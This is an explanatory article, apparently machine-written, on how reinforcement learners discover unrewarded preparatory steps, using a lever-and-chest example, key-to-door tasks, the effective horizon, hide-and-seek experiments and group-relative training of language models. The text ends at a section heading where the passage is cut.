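# Hidden Prerequisites in Reinforcement Learning: When a Reward for the Result Reveals the Steps Before It

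## Learning from reward, and what a hidden prerequisite is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that were followed by higher rewards. Supervised learning, by contrast, trains a program on examples with the right answers attached. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play games and control robots, and to train language models to solve mathematics problems.

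The reward often comes at the end of a series of actions, some of which earn nothing by themselves. If the designers reward a program only for opening a locked door, for example, it has to find out by trial and error that it needs the key. Getting the key is a hidden prerequisite, meaning a step that the reward depends on without the program being told so. Whether rewarding the result is enough for the program to discover such a step depends on how the program updates its behaviour, how often it succeeds by chance and what other rewards it can reach.

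### States, policies and returns

The learner, or agent, is the program that learns, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the environment is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, which may be zero. The learner may see the whole state or only part of it, as a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess, after which the environment resets. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy.

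The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 count as 0.86 if it arrives after fifteen steps. In short tasks of known length, the factor can be 1, so delay does not reduce the reward.

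Returns vary from one episode to the next, because the policy is partly random and the environment may be too. For this reason the theory works with averages. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two:

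A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state. All these quantities are defined for a particular policy and change when it changes. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of picking up a key, which is of little use if the policy does not go on to open the door.

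A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate so far would gather no evidence about the others. It therefore needs exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best. The simplest scheme picks a random action with some small fixed probability and the apparently best one the rest of the time. Other learners draw every action from the policy's own probabilities, so that they explore for as long as those probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

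### A lever and a chest

In a small example task, a room contains a lever and a chest, and each episode has two steps. The learner pulls the lever with probability p = 0.1 at the first step and opens the chest with probability q = 0.2 at the second. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 if the learner has pulled the lever and 0 otherwise. Pulling the lever gives no reward itself. Before training, the learner is equally likely to open the chest whether or not it has pulled the lever, so the expected return is pq = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

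| Step one | Step two | Probability | Return | Episodes in 1,000, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulls the lever | opens the chest | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| pulls the lever | walks away | 0.08 | 0 | 80 |
| leaves the lever | opens the chest | 0.18 | 0 | 180 |
| leaves the lever | walks away | 0.72 | 0 | 720 |

In a thousand episodes, the untrained learner opens the chest about 200 times and finds it empty 180 of those times. It pulls the lever about 100 times, and 80 of those pulls earn nothing because it then leaves without opening the chest. The best policy pulls the lever and then opens the chest in every episode. It earns 1 per episode, fifty times the untrained learner's average.

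### Three kinds of learner

Q-learning is the best-known method that works through values. The learner keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every action in every state. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the highest estimate for the new state (discounted if there is a discount), then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Suppose that it moves halfway each time and that all estimates start at zero. In the first successful episode, the estimate for opening the chest after a pull rises to 0.5. The estimate for pulling the lever stays at zero, because it was updated one step earlier, when all the estimates were still zero. The next time the learner pulls the lever, that estimate rises to 0.25, even if the learner then walks away from the chest. The reward thus affects estimates one step further back with each visit. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*,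 proved that the estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy if the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate, and tries every action in every state infinitely often. They add that, in the random environments their theorem covers, no method could guarantee finding the best policy under weaker conditions.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The learner runs an episode and then changes the parameters so that the actions it took become more probable, in proportion to the return that followed them. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, write the change as

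Δθ = Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ) Rₜ

where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, given the learner's internal summary hₜ of what it has observed, and Rₜ is the return from that step on. One successful episode with the chest makes pulling and opening more probable together, and an episode with a return of zero changes nothing. In practice the learner first subtracts a baseline, which is a prediction of the return. With a constant baseline of 0.02, a success counts as 0.98 and a failure as −0.02, so each failure makes the actions in it slightly less probable. The baseline leaves the average direction of the change as it was and reduces the scatter around it, which is large: a single episode gives a very noisy estimate of the direction in which the policy should move.

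Group-relative training, usually called GRPO, is a form of policy gradient for language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* translates the terms: in that book (2025) the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the state is the prompt with the text written so far, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a grader scores each answer, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the version with an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Each answer then receives the number

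(its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. If only one is correct, it receives about +7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. Every token in an answer gets that answer's number, so the line that made the solution possible gets the same weight as a comma. When all the answers in a group get the same score, their numbers are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

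The literature also calls this number an advantage, but it is rougher than the advantage defined above. It applies to the whole answer, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it compares the answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the alternative, process supervision, as giving a reward at the end of each reasoning step.

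All three learners learn from what happened in the episodes they sampled. None of them starts with a list of the actions the reward depends on or infers from the lever's appearance that it might release the chest.

### Indirect rewards and preparatory actions

A reward is indirect for an action if it depends on that action only through what happens afterwards. The same reward can therefore be direct for one action and indirect for another. The chest's reward is direct for opening the chest but indirect for pulling the lever, because pulling the lever earns nothing unless the learner then opens the chest.

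A preparatory action is one that earns nothing itself but raises the reward that later actions can earn. Pulling the lever is preparatory because opening the chest earns 1 after a pull and 0 without one. This is true even for a learner that never opens the chest and so gains nothing from the pull.

A hidden prerequisite is a preparatory action that the learner must take to earn the reward, although nobody has told it so. For example, a learner might have to pull a lever before it can earn a reward. If a sign read "pull the lever first", the task would still require pulling the lever, but this prerequisite would no longer be hidden from a learner that could read and use the sign.

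Key-to-door is a standard research task with the same structure. In the version used in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo et al., 2021), the learner spends the first 15 steps in a room with a key. It then moves automatically to a second room, where it can collect apples that give an immediate reward. In the last room it can open a door for a reward of 5, but only if it picked up the key. A standard learner collected the apples easily but did not consistently pick up the key. A learner with an added mechanism for linking earlier events to later rewards learned to collect the key, open the door and still take all the apples. The key is a hidden prerequisite for the door, and its value is hard to learn partly because most of the reward in an episode may come from things the key does not affect, such as the apples.

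### Four cases at the border

A reward can arrive late without there being a hidden prerequisite. Suppose the room has no lever, the learner opens the chest at the first step, and the coin drops out ten steps later whatever the learner does in between. The reward is still direct, because opening the chest does not prepare for any later action. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two sources of delay. In one, success requires a further sequence of actions, as with the key and the door. In the other, the outcome takes time to appear and the actions in between are irrelevant. This second kind of delay causes a different problem, since many learning methods give most credit to the actions nearest the reward, and here those actions had no effect on it. But the learner does not have to combine the early action with a later one to see any reward.

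Other steps help without being required. Suppose opening the chest gives a reward of 1 if the learner has pulled the lever and 0.5 if it hasn't. The pull is still preparatory and still rewarded only indirectly, but it is no longer a prerequisite. The untrained learner now gets some reward every time it opens the chest, about 200 times in a thousand episodes, and in 180 of those it had not pulled the lever. With the original chest, every rewarded episode includes a pull.

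Looking something up is often helpful without being strictly required. Hung and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the early step changes the world from tasks in which it only gathers information. In one of their information tasks, the learner must find a coloured square in a maze and, half a minute later, choose the matching colour from a set. A learner that skipped the search could still sometimes guess correctly. Finding the information is a strict prerequisite only when a lucky guess is impossible, though it comes close to being one when there are very many possible answers, as with a long password.

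The remaining cases concern what the learner can see after the step. If pulling the lever visibly lifts a latch on the chest, the second step has two distinct states, latch up and latch down. The learner can form a separate estimate for each and learn to open the chest only when the latch is up. The pull is still a hidden prerequisite, because "hidden" means that the learner has no information that the reward requires it. The latch moves without any reward or explanation, so the first few times, the learner has no reason to treat it differently from anything else that moves.

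If the pull instead slides a bolt inside the wall, the chest looks the same whether or not the lever has been pulled. By the definitions, the lever is exactly as necessary as before, but some learners can no longer learn that pulling it helps. A Q-learner whose table records only what it currently sees has a single row for the chest. At the starting probabilities, its estimate for opening the chest settles near 0.1, because one opening in ten is rewarded. Pulling the lever and leaving it alone both lead to that row, so both receive the same estimate, however many episodes the learner runs. A policy gradient learner that uses the full return avoids this problem because the reward from the chest enters the update for the pull directly. A Q-learner can also avoid it by remembering its last action and including it in the state.

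Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define two separate lengths. Memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward or observation, or to choose an action. Credit assignment length is the number of steps before the better action's total reward first exceeds that of the alternatives. For the lever, the credit assignment length is two steps with or without a latch, since the first step gives no reward either way. The latch changes only the memory needed to predict whether the chest will give a reward. The best policy needs no memory in either version, because it pulls the lever and opens the chest every time. Ni and colleagues describe key-to-door similarly, as a task where a good policy needs only a short memory but predicting the reward can require the whole history of the episode.

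They also found that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, enabled learners to solve tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but did not improve long-term credit assignment. A learner may therefore remember perfectly that it pulled the lever and still fail to connect the pull with the coin.

### Two separate questions

Two questions determine whether a reward for the result will teach the learner to take the earlier step. The first is whether the reward favours the step on average, meaning the step has a positive advantage under the current policy. The answer depends on expected values, so for the lever, anyone who knows p, q and the payment can calculate it without running any episodes.

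The second question is whether the learner can detect this in the episodes it samples. That depends on the size of the advantage, how often informative episodes occur, how many episodes the learner can sample, and how much the return varies for unrelated reasons. For policy gradients, Hung and colleagues offer a signal-to-noise ratio as a measure. It is the squared length of the expected update divided by the variance of the update computed from samples. The sign of the advantage affects the direction of the expected update, and the ratio indicates how well that direction can be distinguished from chance variation.

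Their experiments show that the effect of an early step can become harder to detect even when its value stays the same. In the task with the coloured square, the learner collects apples between the search and the choice. When the apples gave no reward, learners that discounted future rewards only slightly solved the task. When the researchers increased the variance of the apple rewards but held their average fixed, performance broke down entirely. The search still added as much reward in the final room, but fluctuations in the apple rewards obscured its effect on the return. Averaging over more episodes raises the signal-to-noise ratio in proportion to their number, but requires proportionally more data.

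The learner may also detect a clear and frequent signal that points away from the step it needs. This can happen when the reward is deceptive, meaning that local improvements in reward lead away from the best policy.

The second question has two parts, which Pignatelli and colleagues call exploration and credit assignment. Exploration has to produce a successful episode, and credit assignment has to identify which actions led to the success. When the reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost everything the learner does, learning may fail during exploration, before there is any success to learn from. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as an open question what minimum success rate a method needs before it starts to converge on a good policy. In the lever task, the untrained learner succeeds in one episode out of fifty.

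## How a reward for the result can reveal an earlier step

Pulling the lever earns nothing, but the reward in the chest favours it from the start. After a pull, the untrained learner opens the chest with probability q = 0.2, so a pull has an expected return of 0.2. Leaving the lever alone has an expected return of 0. The policy's average from the starting state is pq = 0.02, which gives the two actions these advantages:

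A(pull) = q − pq = 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18

A(leave) = 0 − pq = −0.02

The learner can detect this difference without knowing how the lever affects the chest. Of a thousand episodes, the 100 or so that include a lever pull have an average return of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04, and the others all have a return of 0.

### Each skill makes the other easier to learn

Suppose that two adjustable numbers, a and b, control the policy. They are logits, which means that they can take any value and the logistic function turns them into probabilities. The first sets p and the second sets q, and q is the same with or without a pull. A small increase in a raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and likewise for b and q. Since the expected return is J = pq, the policy gradient has two parts:

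∂J/∂a = p(1 − p)q = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018

∂J/∂b = pq(1 − q) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016

The gradient for pulling equals the probability of a pull times its advantage, 0.1 × 0.18. At these starting values, this gradient is slightly larger than the one for opening the chest, even though only opening the chest gives a reward.

Each gradient contains the other skill's probability as a factor. If q rises to 0.8 while p stays at 0.1, the gradient for pulling grows fourfold, to 0.072. If p rises to 0.5 while q stays at 0.2, the gradient for opening grows fivefold, to 0.08. Learning therefore speeds up as the skills improve. A learner that followed the exact gradient with a step size of 1 would need about 33 updates to raise its return from 0.02 to 0.1, and about 15 more to reach 0.5. But if the learner never opened the chest, the gradient for pulling the lever would be zero.

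Q-learning learns to pull the lever in a different way. It estimates the value of each action as if the learner will take the best actions afterwards, so the estimate for pulling the lever rises towards 1 even while the learner still opens the chest only one time in five. The value moves back one step per visit, so learning is slower when more steps separate the lever from the chest. Suppose a corridor of ten steps lies between them, and the learner can always see whether the latch is up. To keep the count simple, suppose also that it pulls the lever and opens the chest in every episode. If each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the estimate for the lever stays at zero until the twelfth episode, when it becomes 1/4096. It reaches 0.5 after 23 episodes, compared with 3 when there is no corridor.

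How long the lever's estimate takes to rise depends heavily on the size of the updates. If the learner gives all its past updates equal weight, by moving an estimate 1/n of the way toward its new target on the nth visit, the lever's estimate takes tens of thousands of episodes to reach 0.5. Q-learning belongs to a family called temporal-difference methods, which learn from their own estimates for the next state. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates such methods need can grow exponentially with the delay.

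### Delay is different from dependence on a rare follow-up

The corridor makes the lever's value slower to learn but doesn't change it. After a pull, the learner still opens the chest with probability 0.2, so the advantage is still 0.18. If those ten steps contain ten locks, each of which the learner opens with probability 0.2, the delay is about the same, but a pull leads to a reward only about once in ten million attempts, and its advantage almost disappears.

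*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a set of examples that separate the two problems. In the first example, only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. With two actions per step and ten steps, a learner that makes the right first choice and then acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. The expected reward is therefore about 0.002 after the right first action and 0 after the wrong one.

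In the second example, every correct action earns 1 as long as the learner has made no mistake. Under random play, the right first action is now worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or almost 2, while the wrong one is still worth 0. The third example gives the same rewards, but all at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the delay doesn't change the total reward, so the random policy's action values stay the same. The right first action therefore has a clearly higher value than the wrong one under random play, even though it earns no immediate reward.

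Research on offline learning, where the learner studies a fixed record of past episodes, has found similar results. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared records that give a reward for each step with records that give only the total. Their method for learning from totals fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. They proved that learning from totals needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the record covers what a good policy would do. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the good policy takes an action in a state and how often the record contains it. For the untrained learner's episodes with the chest, this ratio is 50, because the best policy always opens the chest after a pull and the record shows this in only 2% of episodes.

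How the steps combine into the reward also matters. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that replacing step rewards with their sum increases the amount of data needed by a single factor of the episode's length. When the episode earns 1 only if every step succeeds, any offline learner may need on the order of 2ᵀ episodes, where T is the number of steps, even if the data cover the individual actions well. The chest task is all-or-nothing in this way, but it stays easy because it has only two steps. For learners that collect their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some problems are exponentially harder with a single reward for the outcome than with a reward at each step.

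### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan based an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), on the observation that random play can reveal the right action. GORP chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. To choose the first, it takes every possible sequence of k actions, runs m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random, and averages their returns. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average. It then chooses the second action the same way, starting every episode with the action it has already chosen, and repeats this until the end of the episode.

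With A possible actions and T steps, GORP tests Aᵏ sequences in each of T rounds, using m episodes of T steps for each sequence. The total number of time steps is

T²Aᵏm = T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

H is the effective horizon. Its definition uses, for each k, the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and then the k that makes H smallest. The name comes from a comparison with the worst case, in which the number of time steps grows with Aᵀ.

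In the lever task, T = 2 and A = 2. If random play opens the chest half the time, k = 1 and m = 1 are enough, because a single episode after a pull has an even chance of finding the reward. H is then 1, and GORP needs 2² × 2¹ = 8 time steps, or four episodes. If random play opens the chest only 20% of the time, k = 1 requires m = 4, which raises H to 3. Trying all four pairs of actions once, with k = 2 and m = 1, then takes fewer time steps because it gives H = 2. In longer tasks, exhaustive search soon needs far more time steps, because each extra step searched multiplies the number by A.

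To test whether H predicts how well ordinary learners do, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 from the grid mazes of MiniGrid. They computed every state and transition so they could calculate exact action values. They then trained two standard learners, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and DQN, for up to 5 million time steps in each environment. PPO is a widely used policy gradient method, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

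In about two-thirds of the environments, a learner could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under random play. PPO usually succeeded where this was true and usually failed where it was not:

| Best action under random play is optimal | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of the others. Among the environments PPO solved, the bound T²Aᴴ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of time steps it needed. The correlation was 0.69 for the best earlier bound and 0.77 for DQN's results. The bound T²Aᴴ was still typically off by a factor of 31. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million time steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵.

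H depends on both the reward and the policy used for random play, so it should also predict the effect of changing either one. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid mazes with potential-based shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing the best policy. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are modest, though the researchers call the predictions accurate, and for DQN an older bound that leaves out distant rewards did better, at 0.70. They also started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments and report that H predicted the effect on training time well. Most of the rival bounds could not predict any effect because they don't depend on the starting policy.

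The theory covers only deterministic environments with a finite set of actions, and calculating H requires a complete table of the environment, which a designer facing a new task rarely has. The theory also leaves out generalisation, a learner's ability to use in one state what it learned in similar ones. PPO fails in 24 environments even though random play points to the right action, so a favourable signal is not always enough.

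Later the same year, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to environments that involve chance in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified the 155 environments so that the previous action repeats with probability 25% at each step. GORP, which replays fixed sequences of actions, solved only 26 of the modified environments. A new version, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the returns of random play, so it can learn from similar states. It solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and each environment it solved was also solved by DQN, PPO or both. In more than half of the modified environments, it was still close to optimal to choose the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random.

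### Hide-and-seek

In a larger experiment, learners discovered preparatory actions to take during a long stretch without reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players, hiders and seekers, in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns anything. At every step after that, each hider earns 1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Players receive a penalty for leaving the play area but no reward for touching an object.

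At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, they had learned to use the preparation phase to build a shelter by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders took only 10 million more episodes to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. By 380 million episodes, the seekers could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

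The reward here is delayed but not sparse. Once the seekers can move, the hiders receive a reward at every step, so a box that blocks the seekers' view for only a few seconds improves the hiders' return. Discounting also shrank later rewards very little. With Baker and colleagues' discount factor of 0.998, a reward 96 steps away still counts for about 83% of its value.

Learning relied on a second network, the critic, that predicts the return from the current state. The learner credits an action when the critic's prediction rises after it. Later changes in the prediction count less, with their weight shrinking by a factor of 0.998 × 0.95 per step, to 0.006 after 96 steps. A hider who locks a ramp early therefore gets most of the credit because the critic predicts better returns once the ramp is locked. Baker and colleagues gave the critic a full view of the environment during training. When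 they limited it to what the players could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

Batch size also mattered. The standard setup used batches of 64,000 ten-step pieces of play, and the agents took 132.3 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of episodes, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. Smaller batches give a noisier estimate of how to change the policy, which would explain the failure, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

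Competition probably helped by creating a hidden curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that nobody designed. Baker and colleagues describe play against equally matched opponents as a natural curriculum. Building a shelter has little advantage against seekers who cannot chase, and locking a ramp has none until the seekers know how to use it. Each new skill on one side gave the next preparatory action on the other side a positive advantage, when the learners already had most of the skills it required.

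The designers also helped by providing the locks and long boxes and by varying the layout between episodes. With fixed boxes, fixed starting positions and no walls, only two of the six stages appeared, although the players were still competing. Measuring what competition contributed would require training new hiders against seekers who were skilled from the start. The experiment is good evidence that a reward for the result can teach steps taken long before it, but weaker evidence that it would do so without an opponent who improves at the right pace.

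### Assigning credit across a long gap

A gap slows learning most when other rewards vary within it. Suppose the learner collects coins between the lever and the chest, and their total varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5. A pull still adds 0.2 to the expected return, but the average return over 100 pulls now has a standard error of 0.5. Getting it back to 0.04 takes about 157,000 episodes instead of 1,000.

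Hung and colleagues, whose coloured-square task showed this effect, also found it in key-to-door, where a standard network with a simple memory did not learn to take the key unless the apple rewards varied little. Their remedy is Temporal Value Transport. When the learner is at the door and its network recalls the moment with the key, the algorithm adds the value predicted at the door to the reward at that earlier moment, so the apple rewards do not affect the calculation. The learner still has to pick up the key by chance in a few episodes before there is anything to recall.

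Even without unrelated rewards, giving all the reward at the end can make learning harder in practice. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* tests this with a game in which a paddle catches falling balls, 20 per episode. A standard learner mastered the game when it was rewarded immediately after each catch. When it received the whole score at the end, it averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps, because the results of the other 19 balls obscured the effect of each catch. Moving the rewards leaves the action values the same, as in the example from Laidlaw and colleagues, but makes them harder to estimate. A learner with a model of how much each past state contributes to later rewards caught all 20 after 60 million steps.

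RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, removes the delay by moving the reward to the steps that caused it. A network with a memory is trained on finished episodes to predict the total return at every step. The change in this prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward. In the chest example, a perfect predictor would start at 0.02, rise to 0.2 when the learner pulls the lever, and reach 1 when the learner opens the chest. The new reward would be 0.18 for pulling the lever, which is exactly that action's advantage, and 0.8 for opening the chest. A correction at the end of each episode keeps its total reward the same, so the best policy does not change.

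Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29, with the clearest gains in games with long delays. They warn that training the predictor takes extra time, very long episodes cause difficulties, and prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

Recent work applies the same idea to language models that act over many turns, for example by searching the web. A 2026 survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes credit assignment as the bottleneck shared by training for reasoning and training for such tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that group-relative training makes the problem worse by using one baseline for the whole attempt. In the lever task, that baseline would be 0.02 at both steps. But once the learner has pulled the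 lever, its expected return is 0.2, so walking away should count as a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.02. The paper proposes re-estimating the value of each step after the attempt is over.

Other methods try to find the important steps without a separate critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, and sets the balance according to how improbable the response was under the model. It reports higher average success rates than the comparison methods on simulated household tasks and online shopping. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarizes its work as it goes and cites certain turns as critical. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives extra weight to the turns that appear to have made the difference. This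 comparison needs at least one successful attempt.

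## Why chance may never reach the result

Pulling the lever has a positive advantage as long as the learner sometimes opens the chest afterwards. But the learner still has to come across the reward, and that takes much longer when the starting probabilities are low. On average, it succeeds in one episode out of 25 with p = q = 0.2, and in one out of 10,000 with p = q = 0.01. At the lower probabilities, there is a 37% chance that it has seen no reward after 10,000 episodes, and it takes about 46,000 episodes to bring that chance down to 1%.

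The argument that a learner may never reach the result has four premises:

1. The reward requires several steps together.
2. The learner gets its experience by sampling from its own policy.
3. Completing only some of the steps earns nothing.
4. The learner changes its policy only in response to differences in reward.

If all four premises hold, the policy doesn't change until it completes every step by chance. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities of the steps, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In real tasks, any of the premises can fail.

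### The combination lock

The usual illustration is a task called the combination lock. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) describe a version with two actions in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. In each state, one action moves the learner to the next state in a chain and the other sends it to a dead end. The learner gets a reward only if it chooses correctly at all H steps.

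With A actions at each of H steps, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/Aᴴ, so success takes Aᴴ attempts on average. A ten-step lock takes about a thousand attempts with two actions and about a million with four. A twenty-step lock with four actions takes about a trillion. Trying each sequence only once just halves the average.

A long task is not necessarily hard to solve by chance, because H counts only the steps at which a wrong choice is fatal, and many tasks let the learner try again. Suppose the learner has ten chances to pull the lever and then ten chances to open the chest, and takes each one with probability 0.01. It pulls the lever at least once in about 10% of episodes and succeeds in one episode out of 109, compared with one out of 10,000 if it had only one chance at each action.

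### The policy determines what the learner tries

A learner samples actions from its own policy, which may be much better or much worse than uniform guessing. Suppose a Q-learner picks a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With two actions, it takes the lower-rated one with probability 0.05. If its estimates favour the wrong action at all ten steps of a lock, it succeeds with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, compared with one in 1,024 for uniform guessing.

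Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this kind of exploration dithering in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. They point out that it ignores how uncertain each estimate is, so the learner keeps trying actions it already has good reason to reject.

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, introduced a measure of how easily such a learner can discover that its current policy is not the best. They call it the myopic exploration gap. For a task with a finite table of states and actions, it is the largest value, over all better policies π′, of

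(V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

where π is the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The number c measures how poorly the learner's exploration covers the two policies. It is the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither π nor π′ takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring learner does.

Suppose the learner's current policy leaves both the lever and the chest alone, but 10% of its actions are random. It pulls the lever and opens the chest in 0.05² = 0.25% of episodes, while the best policy does so every time. This makes c = 400 and the gap 1/√400 = 0.05. Dann and colleagues proved that the number of episodes a learner spends on poor policies grows at most in proportion to 1/gap², apart from factors for the length and complexity of the task. Here 1/gap² is 400, which is also the average number of episodes to the first success. With 2% random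 actions, the gap is 0.01 and the first success takes 10,000 episodes on average.

In the worst case, a learner that takes random actions with probability ε has a gap of (ε/A)^(H/2) times its shortfall from the best return, where A is the number of actions and H is the length of the episode. If the learner's actions do not affect which state comes next, the gap is at least √(ε/A) times the shortfall, however long the episode. Like the effective horizon, the gap is hard to calculate for a new task.

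### When part of the sequence earns something

The gap compares the current policy with any better policy, so the learner does not have to find the best one all at once. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that the learner must cross in 13 steps, with no time for a detour. In one version, only the goal gives a reward. In another, breadcrumbs placed every B steps along the shortest path each give a small reward of 1/(2H).

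| Rewards | Myopic exploration gap |
|---|---|
| Goal only | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) for many poor policies |
| Goal and breadcrumbs on the path | at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2) |

With breadcrumbs, the exponent depends on the distance to the next breadcrumb instead of the distance to the goal. With four actions, 10% random moves and a breadcrumb every three steps, 1/gap² falls from about 3 × 10²¹ to at most 43 million. In a third version, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. Once the learner has a policy that collects all of them, the gap is as small as if only the goal gave a reward.

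### Groups without a success

Group-relative training learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, a group of 8 contains no success with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. Larger groups help, but only if success is not too rare:

| Probability of success | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 64 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (p = q = 0.2) | 72% | 7% |
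| 0.02 (p = 0.1, q = 0.2) | 85% | 27% |
| 0.0001 (p = q = 0.01) | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Groups in which every answer succeeds are equally uninformative. For a success probability s and a group of size G, the total share of uninformative groups is sᴳ + (1 − s)ᴳ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that this formula matched the measured share almost exactly in a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts and groups of 8. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of training for language models that had too much supervised training beforehand.

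*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, across training checkpoints, the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that these failures hold back learning, because a weaker model would fail more problems even if they didn't.

Many versions of group-relative training also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, so differences in reward are not the only thing that can change the policy. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts when all the rewards in a group are equal. But the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point and provides no information about a missing step.

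*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies that engineers have tried. One is to discard uniform groups and sample new ones. At a success probability of 0.02, this takes about 54 answers for each useful group. At 0.0001, it takes about 10,000. Resampling avoids empty updates but doesn't make success more likely. Another remedy uses the model's uncertainty about each token to create a learning signal when all the rewards are equal. This changes the policy, but if every answer scored zero, the scores cannot show which answer came closest.

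*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the method more favourably, as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems that the model solves only some of the time. This helps if the training set contains problems of varying difficulty and skills carry over from one to another, but a learner with only the lever and the chest has no easier problems to practise on.

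### Exact gradients can also vanish

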